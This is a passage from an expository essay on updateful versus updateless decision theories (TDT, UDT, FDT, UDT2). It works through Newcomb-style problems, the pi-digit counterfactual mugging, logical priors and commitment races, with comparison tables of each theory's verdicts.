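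This problem has the same structure as XOR blackmail, with the digit in place of the scandal and the full box in place of the message. Yudkowsky's tentative repair, which lets the box change but keeps the digit fixed, in effect requires the agent to update on her evidence before she supposes that she takes a given action.

In the same discussion, Yudkowsky applied the repair to a prisoner's dilemma in which Omega tells you that agent X will make the same choice as you, but X may be only a piece of paper with "Defect" written on it. Yudkowsky would defect, because nothing he does changes the paper. A commenter replied that Omega's report leaves only mutual cooperation and mutual defection, and that mutual cooperation is better. The commenter was supposing an act and then updating on the report, while Yudkowsky was holding X's choice fixed and letting the report change.

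Predictors that make mistakes also cause difficulty. *Problematic Problems for TDT* says that TDT agents "may well" take one transparent box even if Omega occasionally errs, but mentions that Yudkowsky considered this problem equivalent to counterfactual mugging, in which TDT refuses to pay. Both views have some merit. The predictor's mistakes don't depend on the agent's output, so an agent who sees a full box should first ask whether the predictor has made a mistake.

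Suppose that 1% of the time an error reverses his prediction. If she was sure that she would take one box, the full box shows that there was no error. When she then supposes that she takes both, the box becomes empty, so she takes one. But if she was sure that she would take both, the full box shows that there was an error. When she then supposes that she takes one, the error makes him predict both, and the box is empty again, so she takes both and gets $1,001,000. In each case she does what she expected to do, and in the second the error has the same role as Omega's coin. With these amounts, she takes one box unless she starts out at least 99% sure that she would take both.

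### Choosing a policy after updating

MacDermott and colleagues define only updateful theories that compare acts, and claim that comparing policies after updating would rarely change the choice. The number-assignment problem is a good test of that claim.

Suppose a copy updates on the fact that her number is 1 and then compares policies, assuming that both copies follow whichever policy she is evaluating. Her number rules out nothing that affects the payoffs, so "A for 1, B for 2" is still worth $10 to her. The other copy finds the same winning policies and breaks the tie in the same way, so they choose different letters. If they had updated and compared acts instead, they would have faced Dai's original tie and chosen the same letter. So the claim fails here for an agent who uses logical counterfactuals, or who treats her own rule as evidence about the other copy's. It still holds for a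 follower of CDT, because she can change only her own rule, and so a policy is worth no more to her than the letter it assigns to her number.

In fairness, MacDermott and colleagues limit their graphs to problems with one decision, and this problem has two.

A small change to the prizes shows that an agent who compares policies can still lose by updating. Suppose that when the letters differ, the copy with A gets $12 and the copy with B gets $10, and each copy cares only about her own winnings. After updating, copy 1 prefers "A for 1, B for 2" and copy 2 prefers "B for 1, A for 2", so both return A and get nothing. An updateless agent gives equal weight to being copy 1 or copy 2, so she values both policies at $11. She breaks the tie by a fixed rule, so the copies return different letters and both win money.

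### Writing the theories as programs

Flint's program had no observations, but an earlier project, *Implementing Decision Theory*, included them. It provides a language for specifying problems such as transparent Newcomb, Parfit's hitchhiker and counterfactual mugging. Its Python code solves them with CDT, EDT or UDT and logs every step of the calculation.

In 2026 the reader who questioned riceissa's notation also noticed that Hintze's rule for UDT 1.1 has an act on the left of the equals sign and a policy on the right. riceissa agreed that this was an error, and in the same thread proposed changing the formula for policy-based FDT from FDT(P, x)(x) to FDT(P)(x), so that the choice of policy does not depend on x. The copies with unequal prizes did badly because each chose a policy based on her own number.

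*Understanding Functional Decision Theory as Program Search* (2026) builds the corrected version into its definition of FDT. A decision problem is a program that takes a policy as input and returns a utility, and the agent picks the policy with the highest utility. The program for the twins calls the policy once to get the agent's move and again to get her twin's. It returns 10 if the policy is to cooperate and −5 if the policy is to defect. The program for Newcomb's problem also calls the policy twice, once for the prediction and once for the choice.

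To represent CDT, the post adds a line that overwrites the agent's choice after the prediction has been made. It compares this to a cosmic ray flipping a bit in the agent's hardware at the last moment. If this could happen without Omega foreseeing it, taking both boxes would be right. The post concludes that the two theories disagree about what the environment allows, not about how to decide. A causal decision theorist can reject this conclusion, because she can agree that no cosmic ray will strike and that Omega has foreseen her choice, and still deny that taking the second box makes the first one empty.

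The post's definition is clear, but it differs from the rule in Yudkowsky and Soares's main text. It searches over whole policies and runs the program from the beginning whatever the agent has seen, so it matches the version in their footnotes. It avoids logical counterfactuals only because the programmer decides where to call the policy a second time. That choice is easy for an exact twin, but for a father and son who merely think alike, the programmer would face the same question as someone drawing the graph.

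Programs make the three approaches to updating easy to tell apart. To suppose and then update, the computer runs the program with each possible output and discards the runs that don't produce the observation. To update and then suppose, it infers what the random draws must have been, keeps them, and restarts the program with a different output. To avoid updating, it averages over all the runs. A programmer must choose between the first two before code for an updateful theory can run the hitchhiker problem.

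### The verdicts together

The table below combines the verdicts of riceissa and of MacDermott and colleagues with the results of applying each rule to the remaining problems. A dagger marks an entry that someone disputes or that depends on a detail the theory leaves open.

The cases above explain several of the daggers. Updateful FDT refuses to pay in XOR blackmail only if we don't take its formula literally. Updateless CDT matches the updateless theories in four columns only if the predictor responds to the agent's physical rule. TDT's answer in transparent Newcomb can depend on what the agent expected to do, and its refusal to pay in XOR blackmail depends on Yudkowsky's tentative repair.

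The others have different origins. Yudkowsky later placed Parfit's hitchhiker outside the class of problems that TDT handles. Demski argued in the *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory* that an EDT agent learns to take both boxes if she can predict herself at least as well as Omega can, because her self-knowledge then removes the link between her act and the prediction. The last column assumes that the copies treat the two numbers alike. Dai only suspected that TDT shares UDT 1.0's fault there, and McAllister denied that UDT 1.0 has to fail.

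| Theory | Newcomb | Transparent Newcomb, box full | Parfit's hitchhiker | Twin prisoner's dilemma | XOR blackmail | Counterfactual mugging, after tails | Number assignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | Both | Both | Refuse | Defect | Refuse | Refuse | Same letter |
| EDT | One † | Both | Refuse | Cooperate | Pay | Refuse | Same letter |
| TDT | One | One † | Pay † | Cooperate | Refuse † | Refuse | Same letter † |
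| Updateful FDT | One | Both | Refuse | Cooperate | Refuse † | Refuse | Same letter |
| Updateless CDT | One † | One † | Pay † | Defect | Refuse | Pay † | Same letter |
| Updateless EDT | One | One | Pay | Cooperate | Refuse | Pay | Different letters |
| UDT 1.0 and FDT as printed | One | One | Pay | Cooperate | Refuse | Pay | Same letter † |
| UDT 1.1 and policy-based FDT | One | One | Pay | Cooperate | Refuse | Pay | Different letters |

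## Since 2009: whether to update on logical facts

The term "updateless" doesn't specify which facts an agent declines to update on. She has to observe how a coin landed, which is an empirical fact, but given enough time she could work out whether a certain digit of pi is even, a logical fact, by calculation alone. When Dai proposed UDT 1.0, Yudkowsky asked whether it would still work if an unknown digit of pi replaced the coin. That depends on whether the agent is also *logically updateless*, meaning she still gives weight to what seemed possible before she did the calculation.

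### The mugging with a digit of pi

Nesov posed the problem in September 2009, in *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty*. Omega tells an agent that the 10,000th decimal digit of pi is 8 and asks her for $100 because 8 is even. If the digit had been odd, Omega would have given her $10,000, but only if she would have paid had it been even. She checks the calculation and also gets 8.

Two agents who would both pay after a coin toss can disagree here:

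| | Weight on "even" | Weight on "odd" | Value of paying | Value of refusing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Updateless about empirical facts only | 1 | 0 | −$100 | $0 |
| Keeps her earlier logical prior | 0.5 | 0.5 | $4,950 | $0 |

The first agent refuses. She hasn't discarded any world because of what she saw, but her calculation shows that the digit is even in all of them.

Slepnev gave an argument for paying in *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* (2012):

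1. An AI has to write a program that will face this mugging with the millionth digit of pi. The AI can't calculate the digit, but the program will be able to. The AI keeps whatever the program wins.
2. All that matters is whether the program pays when Omega asks.
3. Writing a program that pays is the same as accepting a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even.
4. If the AI thinks each is equally likely, the bet is worth $4,950, so it writes a program that pays.

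The program then pays even if the digit is as obvious to it as 2 + 2 = 4. An AI that would refuse in the program's place is therefore not reflectively consistent. But Slepnev's argument applies only if the AI once didn't know the digit, so it is no reason for an agent that has always known the digit to pay.

Slepnev was responding to a bargaining problem of Dai's with higher stakes. Because a digit of pi is odd, a paperclip maximiser controls a universe that can hold either 10¹⁰ paperclips or 10²⁰ staples. If the digit had been even, a staple maximiser would have controlled a universe that could hold either 10²⁰ paperclips or 10¹⁰ staples. Before learning the digit, both would have agreed that whichever of them got control would hand it to the other. The staple maximiser now asks the paperclip maximiser to honour that agreement, although it would have returned the favour only if the digit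 were even, which is mathematically impossible.

Readers of Slepnev's post disagreed about whether logical facts are special. One imagined an empirical fact locked in a safe that you can open only by solving a mathematical problem, so that not knowing what is in the safe feels just like not knowing the solution. Another pointed out that in UDT the collection of possible worlds is fixed, and the agent learns from an observation only where she is in it. From a logical fact she can learn what the whole collection is like, which would change her evaluation of every policy. This reader didn't know how the agent should balance her earlier evaluation against her later one, but leaned towards refusing.

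The second reader gave the better reason for treating the two cases differently. After a coin lands tails, an updateless agent can still say that heads was possible, but once she has calculated the digit, she can say only that she used to think "odd" was possible.

### What Omega has to work out

When the digit is odd, Omega has to decide whether the agent would have paid if it had been even. Omega can't find out by simply running her program, because the program would calculate that the digit is odd. If Omega relied on that method, an agent could exploit it by paying if the digit is odd and refusing if it is even. She would win $10,000 in the first case and lose nothing in the second.

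Nesov's Omega edits a copy of her program instead. It replaces the result of the calculation with "even" and sees what the copy does. The agent who pays only on odd digits now gets nothing, because the edited copy refuses to pay.

Dai asked whether Nesov would still pay if the question were about the number 0 instead of a digit of pi, and how Omega could work out what someone would do if 0 were odd. Dai concluded that such questions have no objective answer. The result depends on how Omega constructs the counterfactual, and an agent who knew Omega's method could rewrite herself to suit it. The difficulty disappears if Omega asks what she would do on being *told* that the digit was even, because Omega can run her program on that input.

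Dai also saw a way for her to pay without supposing that a logical truth could have been false. If her calculation returns "even", either the digit is even or she is the edited copy. She can't tell which, so she should act as if she doesn't know the digit. This argument relies on the possibility that she is a simulation, so it works only if Omega actually runs a copy.

In the discussion of his post, Slepnev took up a different solution, which was to compare the lengths of proofs. Suppose the digit is odd. In ordinary logic a false statement implies everything, so "if the digit is even, she pays" and "if the digit is even, she refuses" both have proofs. But if her program contains an instruction to pay whenever the digit is even, the first proof takes a few lines. The second has to establish that the digit is odd, which may take millions of lines, and then derive her refusal from the contradiction.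 Omega goes by the shorter proof and concludes that she would pay.

The two proofs can't both be short, because combining them would give a short proof that the digit can't be even, and proving that was supposed to take millions of lines.

One reader asked why an agent should lose out because the digit has a very short proof. Another answered that a logical fact may serve as a coin only if it is harder to prove than simple facts about the agent. If it were as obvious as 1 = 1, she would have known it in advance and so would never have wanted to commit to paying. Proofs also get shorter when known theorems count as axioms, so agents who know different theorems may disagree about what would have happened.

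The proof-length rule determines the answer to Omega's question in clear cases, but not whether the agent, who knows the digit is even, should care about $10,000 she could have received only if it were odd.

### Choosing an earlier state of knowledge

To pay after doing the calculation, the agent needs a *logical prior*, a set of probabilities for mathematical statements that she keeps regardless of what she later proves. An ordinary prior won't work because if she gives the axioms of arithmetic a probability of 1, the rules of probability require her to give a probability of 1 to everything those axioms imply, including the parity of every digit of pi. She can be unsure about a digit only because she hasn't yet worked out everything her beliefs imply.

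Logical inductors can represent this kind of uncertainty, but Garrabrant explains in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (2017) that they don't provide a suitable prior. A Bayesian's later beliefs are her prior conditioned on what she has learned, so she can always use that prior to compare policies. A logical inductor's beliefs don't have this structure. Garrabrant still thought the problem mattered, because an agent who expects to learn a fact and then act badly on it will want to replace her decision theory.

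She can instead go back to an earlier stage of her own thinking. Slepnev described what this should achieve in *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* (2013): the agent should pay in the mugging, but she can't just ignore the digit, because if someone offers her a simple bet on that same digit, she should calculate it and use the answer.

Demski's *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017) shows how a single early choice can produce both kinds of behaviour. The agent runs a logical inductor for a short time and uses its beliefs to choose a policy for how to use the beliefs it will reach after running much longer. When she chooses, she does not yet know the digit, and the best policy is to pay Omega regardless of what she later calculates the digit to be, but to base her bets on that calculation.

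Her answer now depends on when she chooses the policy. Suppose she would work out the tenth digit of pi after one second, the 10,000th after a minute and the millionth after a day:

| When she chooses her policy | Tenth digit | 10,000th digit | Millionth digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| After half a second | Pay | Pay | Pay |
| After ten seconds | Refuse | Pay | Pay |
| After an hour | Refuse | Refuse | Pay |

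Choosing earlier makes her pay in more cases, but her beliefs at that stage are also less sensible. Demski called the method a dirty trick because it depends on choosing a good moment but provides no guidance on how to do so.

Timing also matters in Newcomb's problem. In Drescher's "Agent Simulates Predictor", the agent has far more computing power than the predictor. If she works out the prediction before she chooses, she treats the contents of the opaque box as known and takes both boxes. The predictor can foresee this without simulating her in full, so it leaves the opaque box empty. If she had chosen a policy before she could work out the prediction, she would have chosen to take one box, and a predictor able to repeat that early calculation would have filled the opaque box. An agent who uses everything she can calculate may therefore fail at Newcomb's problem, which these theories were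 designed to solve.

In another of Demski's examples, someone builds an agent to plant flowers and switches her on only if her code shows that she will plant them. She would rather not, but she prefers planting to never existing. She has to choose her policy before she can infer that she exists, which may be impossible if her existence is among the first things she knows.

In the comments, Richard Ngo suggested using an even earlier state to decide how to choose the policy. Demski preferred to look for a method that respects human intuitions about what to ignore. An AI that ignores too much might hand control to beings that don't exist, while one that ignores too little misses chances to cooperate. Martín Soto, who had worked with Demski on the problem, argued that extra stages only move the trade-off. He thought no general method could identify the right moment, because "too early" and "too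 late" just mean having learned too little or too much, and one would already have to know which information to use.

Diffractor's rule for UDT1.01 suggests one candidate, the agent's beliefs just before she learned the fact. This works for the 10,000th digit of pi, but not for anything she has known from the beginning.

### UDT2

In January 2011 Dai proposed UDT2 on a private mailing list, and later reposted the message in *“UDT2” and “against UD+ASSA”*. UDT2 was meant to solve a problem that arises when one agent can compute far more than another. Dai had described this problem earlier, in a comment on *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, and now called it "unintentional simulation".

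Two UDT agents play a prisoner's dilemma, and both know that agent A has 10¹⁰⁰ steps of computation and agent B has vastly more. While working out the consequences of each choice, B is likely to simulate A and discover what A does. B then treats A's choice as settled and defects.

Dai's solution was for both agents to turn themselves into the same program, K, which simulates the original agents and cooperates only if both become K within a time limit. If B proves that A will become K, it can also prove that A will defect unless B becomes K in time. B then has a reason to become K too, even though it has simulated A.

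UDT2 therefore changes two things:

- The agent chooses among programs she could become, instead of among acts or policies.
- She also chooses when to switch, because the time she spends thinking can affect the outcome.

From time to time she pauses her calculations to ask which program would be best to become now, given her current beliefs. One option is to keep thinking and ask again later.

Dai gave two Newcomb-like problems in which a theory that considers only outputs does badly, because the payoff also depends on how the agent reaches her decision. In one, Omega simulates her for 10¹⁰⁰ steps and predicts one-boxing only if she has chosen one box by then. She has 10²⁰⁰ steps available, but if she uses them she loses the million. In the other, Omega predicts which of a million boxes she will choose and puts $1,000,000 in each of the others, so she needs to be hard to predict.

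UDT2 also handles Dai's number-assignment problem. Both copies can switch to the program "return A if the number is 1, otherwise return B", if each treats its own switch as evidence that the other will switch too.

In the mugging with a digit of pi, the rule favours paying if the agent considers the offer before she calculates the digit. If she kept thinking, she would refuse if the digit was even, so she becomes a program that pays. But if she already knew the digit when she first considered the offer, her beliefs would favour a program that refuses. UDT2 therefore depends on timing, as Demski's method does. When Paul Christiano remarked on how similar the two were, Demski replied that his method was precisely defined and UDT2 wasn't, but that he didn't expect his method to solve any problem that UDT2 would get wrong. By the time of the repost, Dai was not very happy with UDT2.

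In a comment on Chris Leong's *One Doubt About Timeless Decision Theories* (2018), Jessica Taylor summarized what these proposals have in common. A logically updateless agent commits early in "logical time", which is measured by how much anyone has computed, so that even weak predictors can know what she will do.

### Reasons for going this far

Julian Stastny, a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, asked in 2023 what could persuade someone who doesn't already follow UDT to act as it recommends. *Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT* finds that the usual reasons have different implications.

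The first is the argument from commitment. An agent who commits in advance to pay can keep the logical beliefs she has at that time, so the argument covers digits of pi she doesn't yet know. It doesn't cover facts she already knew, or an offer Omega made before she committed.

An agent might instead care about the world where the coin landed heads, perhaps because she thinks that world exists. This gives her a reason to pay even if she never had a chance to commit to paying. But the digits of pi are the same in every possible world, and Stastny thinks it makes no sense to care about impossible worlds. The agent could care about worlds where Omega bet on the opposite parity, though nothing guarantees that such worlds exist.

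She might also pay because she could be Omega's simulation. Nobody can simulate an agent in a world where the digit really is different, but a simulator could sometimes fool her about the digit. Omega might also simulate a version of her with different goals, and that version would have no reason to help her.

The last approach is to reject every other theory. Stastny thinks the best argument for doing so is that updateful theories depend on dubious rules for self-locating credence. But that argument doesn't show that an agent should ignore a proof. In the mugging with a digit of pi, someone can reasonably say that she wins by keeping her $100.

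| Reason for acting as UDT recommends | Pay after a coin toss she had no chance to prepare for? | Pay when she has always known the digit? |
|---|---|---|
| An earlier commitment | No | No |
| Caring about the other world | Yes | Only if she cares about impossible worlds |
| Possibly being a simulation | Yes | Unclear |
| Rejecting the other theories | Yes | Open |

Nesov replied that she could treat the matter as a trade among three agents. The first knows that the digit is odd, the second is a hypothetical agent who knows that it is even, and the third doesn't know which it is. The first has no direct reason to deal with the second, who can't exist. But the third takes the second seriously, and the first takes the third seriously, so the first has an indirect reason to honour a deal with the second. The most doubtful step is the first agent's concern for someone who is merely ignorant.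 If the third agent is her past self, this is the cooperation with one's past self that *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* recommends, and anyone who rejects that will reject Nesov's trade too.

A simpler position is to ignore observations but always use the results of calculations. An agent who does this never has a reason to avoid thinking. She refuses to pay when an offer depends on a digit of pi she has already worked out, which may lose her little money if such offers are rare. But she also takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem when she can out-calculate the predictor, which seems a more ordinary situation.

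In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (2023), Dai was no longer sure that UDT was even on the right track, and listed seven problems, most of them wide open. One is that nobody knows how to make the most obvious version of logical updatelessness work, because of *commitment races*. If one agent can gain by making a demand before working out what others will do, so can the others, which gives each a reason to commit earlier, after less thought. A logically updateless agent makes this kind of commitment when it chooses a policy from an early state of knowledge.

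Some of Dai's other doubts aren't about logical facts. UDT assumes that an agent doesn't specially favour the person she happens to be, but people do. It also assumes that she can read her own source code, which people can't. And in a population made up mostly of TDT or UDT agents, a few unidentified CDT agents do better in one-shot prisoner's dilemmas, so it isn't clear why a CDT agent should want to change.

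Soto replied that he and Demski had spent months formalising logical updatelessness with logical inductors and had run into some of the same problems, including commitment races. Vanessa Kosoy was more optimistic, and thought that progress on infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning agents, supported the intuition behind UDT, if not its old formal versions. In infra-Bayesianism, the choice of prior is subjective, and no prior is best in every universe. Dai said that such an answer would be pretty unsatisfying.

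In November 2025 Dai still counted these matters as unsolved. *Problems I've tried to legibilize*, a list of AI risk problems that Dai has tried to make easier to understand, includes the interaction between bargaining and logical uncertainty. It also lists UDT among ideas that have problems of their own.

### Where each version stands

The original theories differ most clearly when Omega tells the agent the digit and she can't check it. A TDT agent updates on what she hears, so she refuses to pay. Under UDT and published FDT, Omega's statement is only an input, so the agent pays if she still gives each parity a probability of 0.5.

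| Version | She has only Omega's word for the digit | She has calculated the digit herself |
|---|---|---|
| TDT | Refuse | Refuse |
| UDT 1.0 and UDT 1.1 | Pay | Open: depends on whether the mathematical intuition uses the result |
| FDT as published | Pay | Open: depends on when she fixed her probabilities |
| UDT2 | Pay | Pay only if she switched programs before calculating |
| Demski's policy selection | Pay | Pay only if she chose her policy before she could work out the digit |

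UDT 1.1 is no clearer than UDT 1.0 on this point. Its agent ignores her observation when comparing policies, but if her mathematical intuition calculates the digit during the comparison, every policy that includes paying looks $100 worse.

Yudkowsky and Soares's published FDT rule doesn't specify whether the agent's probabilities should reflect everything she has calculated so far or what she believed at some earlier time. On this narrower question, Bensinger was right that accepting FDT doesn't commit anyone to a view about logical priors.
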